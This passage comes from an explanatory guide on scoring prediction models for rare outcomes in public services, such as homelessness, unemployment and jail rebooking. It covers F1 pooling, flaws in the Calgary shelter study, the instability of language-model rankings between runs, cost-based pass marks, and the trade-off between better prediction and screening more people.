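Computing F1 from the mean precision and mean recall gives a third value, 0.73. Of the three, the pooled F1 of 0.58 best describes the results on the 1,504 documents, since 19 of the 33 flags were wrong.

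Pooled F1 and mean F1 differ because they weight the folds differently. F1 is twice the number of cases found divided by the number of cases plus the number of flags. That denominator is 6, 9, 21 and 12 in the four folds. Pooling weights each fold by its denominator, so the third fold, which has 13 of the 19 false alarms, counts for 44% and the perfect first fold for 12.5%. A plain mean gives each fold 25%.

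Averaging F1 across folds can also lower the score. *Model validation in machine learning* has an example with folds of 10 and 90 people in which the mean F1 is 73.3% and the pooled F1 is 79.6%. Forman and Scholz simulated ten-fold cross-validation a million times for a model whose true F1 they knew, and only the pooled F1 was almost exactly right on average. When a class is rare, a model will sometimes flag nobody in a fold. Counting that fold as zero lowers the mean, while skipping it raises the mean. Counting it as zero therefore favours models that flag more people, including those that raise more false alarms.

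Counts can be pooled across folds, but the scores that models give people can't, because each fold has its own trained model and a 0.4 from one may mean something different from a 0.4 from another. In a second example from Forman and Scholz, the ROC AUCs in four folds averaged 92%, but merging the scores into one ranking gave an AUC of 80%. ROC AUC and precision at k should be computed within each fold and then averaged. Averaging over groups also makes sense when each group deserves equal weight, as when a city wants a model that works in every shelter, large or small.

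Significance tests that treat cross-validation folds as independent are also unreliable, because any two folds' models share most of their training data. Zeng, Li and colleagues, in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, found such tests in 204 of 210 studies from leading journals that compared models. In simulations with two equally good models, these tests found a significant difference about 19% of the time instead of 5%. Repeating the cross-validation 30 times, which many guides recommend for stability, raised the rate to 77%.

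Zeng and colleagues propose splitting the people at random into two halves, cross-validating separately within each, then repeating the process. The halves share no one, so the difference between their results shows how much the results vary by chance. An agency choosing between two finished models can avoid the problem by testing both on one later group of people and using a paired interval.

### Scores from different papers

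Published scores for the same kind of outcome can't be ranked unless the test populations match. Precision and F1 depend on prevalence, and studies usually also differ in the label, the time window and the unit they count.

John and Messier got very different results from the same rule at one shelter, depending on how they tested it. The rule flags clients with at least 28 nights in 30 days and no bans. Among 12,175 recently active clients, it had a precision of 0.46, a recall of 0.45 and an F1 of 0.46. When they ran it on all 32,346 clients at every monthly housing meeting, precision was 0.60, recall was 0.85 and F1 was 0.71. The wider group contained many people who were easy to rule out, and each client had many chances to trigger the rule.

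John and Messier describe the monthly results as similar to those of the London, Ontario neural network, but the scores don't establish whether the methods are equally good or one is better. The London data had a lower prevalence, which lowers precision, and many rows for people who were already chronic, which makes high recall easier to reach.

### The Calgary shelter study

Messier and colleagues avoided most of these problems by testing three methods on the same 18,398 newcomers with the same label, the Canadian federal definition. 1,549 of them (8.4%) went on to meet it. The logistic regression used a client's age and number of nights in the shelter. The neural network used those and eight other counts, including bans, counselling sessions and staff notes that mentioned the police or violence. The third method was a rule that flags anyone who sleeps in the shelter on at least 67 days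 out of 90. The F1 scores below are calculated from the published counts.

| Method | Flagged | True positives | False positives | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 760 | 490 | 270 | 0.645 | 0.316 | 0.42 | 0.928 |
| Neural network | 842 | 546 | 296 | 0.648 | 0.352 | 0.46 | 0.929 |
| Rule on nights | 2,508 | 1,526 | 982 | 0.608 | 0.985 | 0.75 | 0.945 |

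The learned models' precision is about four percentage points higher than the rule's, but the rule has higher recall, F1 and accuracy. The gap in precision is barely larger than chance could produce. If the logistic regression's list and the rule's list were separate samples, the interval for the difference would run from about zero to 0.075.

The scores conflict because the rule flagged three times as many people as the learned models. Over the study's 101 months, the rule flagged an average of about 25 clients a month, and the shelter's housing programmes had housed roughly twice that number. The learned models flagged seven or eight a month, which would have left most of the places unused. Messier and colleagues do not state the cut-offs that produced such short lists.

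A fair comparison would lower both models' cut-offs until each flagged 2,508 people. For the logistic regression to equal the rule, the next 1,748 people in its ranking would have to include 1,036 of the 1,059 chronic clients it had missed. Alternatively, the rule could rank clients by number of nights and flag only the top 760. The study reports neither test, so it does not show which method ranks people best.

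### Which 90 days did the rule see?

A recall of 0.985 is surprisingly high for a forecast made after 90 days. Messier and colleagues write that all their techniques use a 90-day window starting on a client's first night in the shelter. If the rule does too, all but 23 of the 1,549 people who ever became chronic, some of them years later, slept there on at least 67 of their first 90 days. Chronic clients do not usually behave so uniformly. In John and Messier's larger sample from the same shelter, the median chronic client had five separate episodes and slept there on 41% of the days between the first stay and the last.

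The other two methods give a second reason for doubt. The rule found at least 1,036 chronic clients whom the logistic regression missed, and it raised no more than 982 false alarms. So at least 51% of the people whom only the rule flagged became chronic, however much the two lists overlapped. The logistic regression missed them even though it had a count of nights for each one. The neural network had the same count, and Messier and colleagues chose its settings for accuracy, yet it would have classified another 294 people correctly if it had copied the rule.

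The most likely explanation is that the rule used any 90-day stretch in a client's record, while the learned models used only the first. The paper does not confirm this, and its description of the method suggests otherwise. If the explanation is right, the rule had up to ten years of records, and its recall includes people it would have flagged long after they arrived, too late for an early warning and perhaps after they had already met the definition.

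John and Messier's follow-up is consistent with this reading but doesn't prove it. A rule with a cut-off of 78 nights in 90 days had a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.53 when tested once on each client's early record. The same rule had a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.75 when run every month on the latest 90 days. The highest recall that any setting reached on early records was 0.86, with a precision of 0.53. The early-record tests covered only active clients, who are harder to tell apart, so part of the shortfall from 0.985 may be due to the population tested.

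### Are the false positives near misses?

Messier and colleagues have a further argument for the rule. As noted earlier, a false positive with 179 nights in a year counts the same as one with a single night, although the first person is far more in need of housing. They therefore compared the full shelter histories of everyone each method flagged:

| | Logistic regression | Neural network | Rule on nights |
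|---|---|---|---|
| Median nights in shelter | 412.5 | 394 | 362 |
| Nights at the 10th percentile | 113 | 108 | 120 |
| Median days from first stay to last | 1,055 | 1,091 | 1,397 |
| Median share of those days in shelter | 61% | 60% | 37% |
| Median episodes | 3 | 3 | 4 |

They conclude that all three methods pick people with a strong claim to housing, that most false positives are near misses, and that a shelter may as well use the method that can be run in a spreadsheet.

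The starting point is sound, because a yes-or-no label ignores the difference between 179 nights and one. But the histories combine true and false positives, and more than 60% of each group are true positives, who by definition have at least 180 nights. Even if all 982 of the rule's false positives had slept in the shelter for only 67 nights, the fewest the rule allows, the median for the whole list would still be at least 180. The medians therefore show almost nothing about the false positives.

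About 250 people, a tenth of the rule's list, had 120 nights or fewer over their entire record. They can't have reached 180 nights within one year, so none of them can be chronic, and they make up about a quarter of the rule's false positives. About 28% of the logistic regression's false positives had 113 nights or fewer, so they can't be chronic either.

For the rule that flags 28 nights in 30 days, John and Messier later tabulated the false positives separately. The 1,792 people wrongly flagged had a median of 153 nights in the shelter, compared with five for all clients who did not become chronic, and John and Messier consider them excellent candidates for housing. But their nights were spread over a median of 1,210 days, and the typical person slept in the shelter on 16% of those days. Most resemble episodic users who return over several years, rather than people who fell one night short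 of the chronic threshold.

The argument therefore holds in a weaker form. Many false positives need help, so precision understates how useful these lists are. But this favours the rule over the learned models only if the rule's false positives are at least as needy as the models', and the Calgary study does not separate false positives by method.

A team persuaded by the near-miss argument can use a graded outcome, such as nights in shelter over the following year, and compare the average per person flagged when every method flags the same number of people. It should choose the outcome before seeing the results, because evaluators who look at people's histories afterwards can find an excuse for almost any false alarm.

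### When one competitor is a language model

A general-purpose language model is easy to add to a comparison because it can read a client's answers and name the household that should come first without training on local data. It is hard to score, however, because a chat model usually returns only a choice, which may change when someone asks again. The language models in the veterans study gave each patient a risk score.

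Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, tested this on homelessness services in St. Louis. In their first experiment, eight language models each chose which household in each of ten pairs should get transitional housing, a scarce and intensive service, and which should get emergency shelter. Each model answered every question ten times. When the models saw only household data, they tended to give the same answer to the same pair each time, but they favoured the household at higher risk in some pairs and the household more likely to do well in others. Members of the public showed a similar mixture in an earlier study.

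The second experiment used real assessments of 1,584 households from 2021 to 2024. To keep the data private, the team used only two small models that it could run on its own computers, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek's 7B chat model. It sampled about 40% of all possible pairs of households and asked the model to choose one household from each, which meant roughly 21,000 choices for the 325 single adults alone. The Rank Centrality algorithm then turned these choices into a ranking. It works like a random walk that tends to move from each household to one the model preferred, and the households where the walk spends the most time rank highest.

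The team ran the whole process twice for each model. In the table, agreement is a rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The ROC AUCs measure how well each ranking predicts which households received intensive housing help. The VI-SPDAT and RMFS are questionnaire scores that local services used to set priorities.

| | Single adults | Families | Young people |
|---|---|---|---|
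| Households (number helped) | 325 (68) | 698 (116) | 561 (103) |
| Agreement between two Llama runs | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Agreement between two DeepSeek runs | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| ROC AUC, VI-SPDAT | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| ROC AUC, RMFS | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| ROC AUC, Llama (two runs) | 0.62, 0.62 | 0.52, 0.54 | 0.51, 0.53 |
| ROC AUC, DeepSeek (two runs) | 0.52, 0.51 | 0.51, 0.54 | 0.54, 0.51 |

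The disagreement between runs is the most damaging result. If a service had room for 40 of the 325 single adults, an agreement of 0.25 and a smooth relation between the two rankings would mean that the two Llama runs shared only about nine of their top 40 names. Two random lists would share about five. Yet both runs have a ROC AUC of 0.62, so a table of scores would make the model look stable. Some of the disagreement may come from drawing different pairs in each run.

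The language models' rankings were almost unrelated to the questionnaire scores, with correlations between −0.20 and 0.22. Pokharel and colleagues conclude that the models failed to capture vulnerability, but their prompt asked which household should get transitional housing, without naming vulnerability as the criterion. A model that gave the place to the household most likely to benefit would rank people differently from a vulnerability score without making a mistake.

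The comparison with actual decisions is also weaker than it looks. For single adults, the intervals overlap (0.62 to 0.76 for the VI-SPDAT and 0.54 to 0.69 for the first Llama run), and the study gives no paired interval for the difference. Caseworkers were supposed to consult the VI-SPDAT scores, which gives those scores an advantage in predicting their decisions. Receiving help is also different from needing it, so these ROC AUCs measure agreement with current practice. The models were small and date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how well a much stronger model would do.

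Run-to-run variation can also cast doubt on small gains on ordinary classification tasks. *From Confusion to Clarity* (2026), which tests ways to help a language model choose between similar categories, reports a gain of 1.2 points in macro F1 over the next-best method on one data set, with a paired interval of 0.2 to 2.2. But running the same classifier again moved its scores by up to 1.8 points. A paired bootstrap on one set of answers accounts for chance in which cases were in the test, but not for chance in the model's answers.

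An evaluator should run a language model several times on the whole test set, and report how much the number of cases found varies between runs and how many people every run flags. Asking the model the same question about each person many times and counting the "yes" answers gives a rough score for ranking. If the model gives only one yes or no per person, the evaluator can use the number of people it flags as the list length for the comparison. For example, if it flags 120 people, the evaluator should judge every other model and baseline on its own top 120.

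## Deciding whether the results are good enough to use

Comparing models shows which one is best, but even the best one may not be good enough to use. As with the outcome itself, an agency should decide how well a model must perform on the rare class before it sees any results.

### Setting the pass mark

Some evaluators choose round numbers as minimum standards. *Instruments for the assessment of suicide risk*, a systematic review, required a recall above 80% and a false positive rate below 50%. The reviewers reasoned that missing more than one in five people would be unacceptable for such a serious outcome. These requirements limit misses but still allow many false alarms. If 1% of patients have the outcome, an instrument that barely meets them finds 8 of the 10 cases in every 1,000 patients and wrongly flags 495 others. The fixed minimum of 0.65 in the English children's social care study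 had a similar weakness because it did not account for prevalence.

It is better to start from what the service does after a flag. If helping one person costs c, the help prevents the outcome for a share e of those who would otherwise have it, and preventing one case is worth V, the programme breaks even at:

minimum precision = c / (e × V)

This is the cost-based cut-off from earlier, applied to the whole list instead of the last person on it.

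The precision a model needs can be surprisingly low. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* describes an economic evaluation for US primary care that assumed a false positive rate of 5%. If the help was a safety plan and phone calls, the model needed a precision of only 0.8% for suicide attempts and 0.07% for suicide deaths. If the help was cognitive behavioural therapy, which takes more resources, it needed 1.7% and 0.2%. A precision of 0.07% means about one correct flag in 1,400, which would look absurd in a results table that left out the costs.

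### A worked example from Los Angeles County

Los Angeles County's Homelessness Prevention Unit uses a model to find people at high risk of homelessness among those who recently used county services. Staff offer them a few months of case management and money for rent and other needs. According to California Policy Lab's *The Homelessness Prevention Unit*, people on the high-risk list become homeless at nearly 3.5 times the rate of everyone eligible. In test data from 2019, the model missed 61% of the men and 62% of the women who became homeless.

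Blackwell, Caprara and colleagues (2025), in *Early Outcomes from the Los Angeles County Homelessness Prevention Unit*, followed 1,620 people from the list whom staff tried to contact in 2022 and early 2023. About 30% had some record of homelessness within 18 months, 21% enrolled, and the programme cost just over $12,000 per enrolled household.

These figures are enough for a rough consequence table. A precision of 30% is 3.5 times the base rate, so the prevalence is about 8.6%. With a recall of 38%, the list would then include about 110 of every 1,000 people. The table assumes that the 2019 and 2022 figures describe the same model and population, that people who enrol have the same risk as the rest of the list, and that the help works for half of those who would otherwise become homeless.

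| Per 1,000 eligible people | Flag nobody | 110 at random | The model's 110 | A perfect list of 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future cases found | 0 | 9 | 33 | 86 |
| Missed | 86 | 77 | 53 | 0 |
| Wrongly flagged | 0 | 101 | 77 | 24 |
| People who enrol | 0 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Enrolled people who would have become homeless | 0 | 2 | 7 | 18 |
| Programme cost | $0 | $280,000 | $280,000 | $280,000 |
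| Cost per case prevented | – | $280,000 | $80,000 | $31,000 |

If the county values preventing a case at $100,000 and the help prevents half of the cases it reaches, the minimum precision is $12,000 / (0.5 × $100,000), or 24%, and the model passes. If the help prevents only a quarter of them, the minimum rises to 48% and the same model fails. Whether the model is good enough therefore depends on how well the help works as well as on the confusion matrix.

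Nobody knows that effect yet. Blackwell and colleagues found that 26.6% of enrolled people had a record of homelessness, against 30.9% of similar people who did not enrol, a difference that was not statistically significant. If that difference were the true effect, preventing one case would cost about $280,000. Enrolled people were 71% less likely to use street outreach or temporary housing (1.8% against 6.2%), but people who agree to enrol may differ from people who don't. A randomised trial began in February 2023, with results expected in 2027.

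The minimum should also come with a rule for how sure the evaluators must be that the model meets it. If the test covers 1,000 people and 33 of 110 flags are right, the 95% interval for precision is 22% to 39%, which includes the 24% minimum. With 10,000 people and the same rates, the interval is 27% to 33%. A county that requires the lower end of the interval to be above the minimum would reject the model after the small test and accept it after the large one.

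A complete pass mark for this service might require that, at 110 flags per 1,000 people, the lower end of the interval for precision is above 24% and the model finds more cases than the best simple rule that flags the same number of people. It could add a minimum recall for people who have never been homeless, because the Allegheny County model did so badly on them. For a child-protection agency, c would have to include the harm that an investigation does to a family that did not need one.

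### How predictable life outcomes are

The required standard may also be one that no model could meet. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tested how well over 15,000 features collected between birth and age nine could predict 484 outcomes at age 15, such as school suspension, health and household income. The data came from the Future of Families and Child Wellbeing Study, which has followed children born in large US cities between 1998 and 2000 and includes extra families with unmarried parents.

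For each outcome they trained up to 15,160 models on data from up to 2,121 families. They chose the best model on one part of the data and scored it on another. Their measure was R²:

R² = 1 − (model's squared errors) / (squared errors from predicting the average for everyone)

An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than predicting the average, and a negative value is worse. For a yes-or-no outcome, R² uses the same squared errors as the Brier score.

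The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes it was zero or below. The most predictable outcomes were mostly stable ones, such as whether the child's biological parents were married (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). Cantrell and colleagues also compared each winning model with a regression on a single feature. The median gain was 0.01, and the one-feature model did better for 31% of outcomes. In an earlier contest on the same survey, hundreds of researchers tried to predict six outcomes, and the best entries only modestly beat a regression on four variables.

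Prediction in public services is easier than in this setting in some ways and harder in others. Public services usually predict weeks or months ahead instead of six years, and they often have records on far more people, but with less information about each person. They also have to predict a later period than the one their training data covers, which the survey test did not require. The study used standard methods and did not test newer ones, such as models pretrained on many tables of data.

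A model with a low R² can still be useful for a rare class. Suppose the Los Angeles model gave only two probabilities, 30% to people on the list and 6% to everyone else. Its R² would be about 0.07, but its list would include 3.5 times as many future cases as a random list of the same size.

### What a weak result may mean

A model may do badly on the rare class because of the model itself, the data or the outcome, and each cause needs a different response. Comparing several kinds of model helps to identify the cause. If a well-tuned regression, a tree-based model and a neural network all reach about the same recall for the same list length, a fourth model is unlikely to do much better. If one has much lower recall than the others, the problem is probably in how it was trained.

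Training the model on a quarter, a half and then all of the data shows whether more records would help. If recall is still rising, they probably would. If it has levelled off, the data may lack useful information or the outcome may be hard to predict, and the only direct way to find out which is to add new information. Cantrell and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which a small survey predicted births better than a large population register, largely because the survey asked people whether they intended to have children. Using the register alone had made births look harder to predict than they were.

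Real cases missing from the records count as false alarms, so poor labels can make an outcome look unforeseeable. The evaluators should therefore check a sample of the false alarms by hand. The remaining errors may be due to chance events after the prediction date, such as a job loss, an illness or a relative's offer of a spare room. Better modelling cannot recover these events because the records could not have contained them.

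### Better prediction or more screening

Even when a better model is possible, it may not be the best use of the money. A service can also find more people by assessing more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare the two. In their model, a service wants to find the worst-off share β of a population and can screen a share α, starting with the worst predicted outcomes. The value of the system is the share of the worst-off group that it screens, which is recall at k. If outcomes and predictions follow a bell curve:

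recall = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); √R²) / β

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a share of the population into a point on the standard bell curve, and Φ₂ is the probability that a person falls below both points when predictions and outcomes have a correlation of √R². The table applies the formula to a service that wants to find the worst-off 15% and can screen 15% of the population.

| R² now | Recall now | If it screens 25% | If R² rises by 0.10 |
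|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random selection) | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Better prediction helps more than extra screening when the service has no useful model or an almost perfect one. Extra screening helps more in between, where most real systems are. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call the gain from screening divided by the gain from prediction the prediction-access ratio. In the middle row it is about 2.3, so the service should expand screening unless the extra capacity costs more than 2.3 times as much as the better model. They prove that for small, equal steps the ratio is at least 1 whenever R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the target group is between 3% and 50% of the population, and the service screens no more people than the target group contains. The ratio becomes very large when capacity is very small.

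They then tested the idea on German records of 553,980 spells of unemployment. A model trained on spells that began in 2010 and 2011 predicted how long those beginning in 2015 would last, with an R² of 0.15. About 15% of spells lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment. Their recall figures translate into these counts:

| Screened per 1,000 jobseekers | Long-term unemployed found | Missed | Screened without need | Share in need among people added |
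|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42 | 108 | 58 | 42% |
| 250 | 84 | 66 | 166 | 28% |
| 400 | about 112 | 38 | 288 | 19% |

Finding three quarters of the long-term unemployed means screening 40% of all jobseekers. That may be reasonable if the people selected get a short interview, but wasteful if they get a training course. A decision tree four levels deep, which fits on one sheet of paper, found between 1% and 8% fewer of the long-term unemployed than the full model. An agency could close that gap with some extra interviews.

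The argument has two weak points. It assumes that a false alarm does no harm beyond using up a place, which is not true of an investigation. It also compares 0.10 of R² with ten points of capacity, which are not equally easy to gain. An employment office can hire interviewers, but the survey results above make it doubtful that many agencies could gain another 0.10 of R² from modelling alone.

In *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) compute the trade-off directly from an agency's own data, without assuming a bell curve. They calculate the benefit of the best targeting rule for every combination of design choices, such as how much data to collect, how many people to serve and how much to give each one. The agency then looks for the best combination it can afford.

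For German jobseekers, most of the gain from prediction came from one group of features, which described people's past dealings with the employment agency. If each further group cost as much as five points of capacity, the agency should buy that first group early and then spend on capacity.

In their second case, they used a survey of 4,694 Ethiopian households to simulate a programme that pays $100 to households that look poor in a $13 survey. When the goal was to reach as many households below the poverty line as possible, a typical programme that surveyed 20% of households and paid 5% was already splitting its money well. With the same data and costs but a goal that gave more weight to the poorest households, the programme should have moved money from payments to surveys. An agency therefore has to settle its goal before it can judge whether better prediction is worth buying.

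### Why a well-predicted class is not yet a helped one

Recall measures the share of cases a service finds, but finding people only matters if the help they get changes what happens next. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, distinguish a person's baseline risk, the expected outcome without help, from the treatment effect, the difference that help makes. Suppose 100 people have an 80% risk that help lowers to 75%, and another 100 have a 40% risk that it lowers to 25%. Helping the first group prevents five cases and helping the second prevents 15, but ranking by risk puts the first group ahead.

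Choosing whom to help by risk can still be right. Liu and colleagues note that helping the neediest first fits common ideas of fairness, and they ask agencies to make that choice openly. Risk is also much easier to estimate, because this requires only records from before the programme, while estimating the programme's effects usually requires a randomised trial.

*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) tested choosing people by risk against choosing them by estimated effect, using five randomised trials that included job training, class sizes and grants to very poor families. In most of the trials, people at higher risk benefited more on average, but the effects varied widely among people with the same risk. Choosing by estimated effect did much better when the estimates were accurate, which the researchers simulated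 by letting the model see part of the outcome in advance. With the information that most of the trials had collected, the estimates were not accurate enough. Ranking by risk is therefore a reasonable default for an agency without a trial, but the agency is assuming, without having checked, that people at higher risk benefit more from its service.

### Outreach to people at risk of returning to jail

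In *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach*, Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues (2025) built a model to predict which people released from jail in Johnson County, Kansas, in the past three years would be booked again within a year. The county's mental health team could contact 100 people a month, so the researchers judged models by precision at 100. In the last validation period, 82 of the 100 people with the highest scores went back to jail. Ranking people by their number of bookings in the past year would have found about 73.

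The researchers then ran a randomised trial among county residents with a history of mental health needs. Each month the team contacted 40 people from the top of the risk ranking, 40 from the middle fifth and 20 from the bottom two fifths, without knowing which group each person came from. A control group, chosen in the same way, received only the usual services. The table gives the results for the high-risk group, with 276 people assigned to outreach and 232 controls. It includes everyone assigned to outreach, whether or not the team reached them.

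| Within a year | Control group | Effect of outreach | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used county mental health services | 16% | +10.8 points | +3.9 to +17.7 | 0.002 |
| Entered a mental health programme | 10% | +4.5 points | −1.0 to +10.0 | 0.10 |
| Ambulance call | 17% | −2.9 points | −9.2 to +3.4 | 0.37 |
| Arrest | 24% | −6.0 points | −13.3 to +1.3 | 0.10 |
| Jail booking | 51% | −3.7 points | −12.5 to +5.1 | 0.41 |
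| Days in jail | 44.1 | −11.8 days | −25.1 to +1.5 | 0.08 |

Only the rise in use of mental health services is clear. The criminal justice results all point towards less contact, but each could be due to chance. Jail booking, the outcome the model was built to predict, is the least certain of them. A trial would need nearly 3,000 people in each group to detect a drop of 3.7 points reliably.

The effects were small and inconsistent in the middle and lower groups, so the trial gives some support to choosing people by risk. It cannot show where on the ranking outreach works best, because the high-risk group came from the very top and the next group from well below it.

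In the control group, 51% of the high-risk people returned to jail, compared with 82% in validation. The trial covered a narrower population and removed people for a year once they had been on the list twice, so it included lower-ranked people. The pandemic also cut monthly bookings by about 40%. An agency that had based its pass mark on 82% would have greatly overestimated the benefit of each contact.

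### When the rare class fails the mark

An agency whose model fails has several options, and it can combine them.

An agency can use a simple rule instead of a complex model. The Calgary rule based on nights in shelter, the German decision tree and the count of past bookings in Johnson County each came close to a more complex model or beat it. A simple rule still has to meet the same standard, but it costs less to run and staff can explain it to the person concerned.

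An agency can screen more people and check them before giving expensive help. *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation* (2026) calculates that a check is worthwhile if it costs less than (1 − q) times the help, where q is the person's risk, because help given without a check is wasted with probability 1 − q. If the risk is 30% and the help costs $12,000, it is worth spending up to $8,400 on a check. This assumes that the check settles whether the person needs help. A caseworker can confirm rent arrears today but not a spell of homelessness next spring, so the limit is lower for prevention work.

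If the results aren't good enough, the agency can predict something else. Predicting over a shorter period or choosing a broader outcome may help. In the survey study, scales that combined several questions had a median R² of 0.06, against 0.02 for other outcomes. The new class has different consequences, so the agency needs to set a new pass mark before it sees the new scores.

An agency can also keep its present method, such as eligibility categories or a waiting list, instead of using a model. This is the right choice when the help itself has little effect. If the Los Angeles programme prevented only one in ten of the cases it reached, the minimum precision at a value of $100,000 per case would be 120%, which even a perfect list could not reach. The county would do better to spend the money on improving the help.
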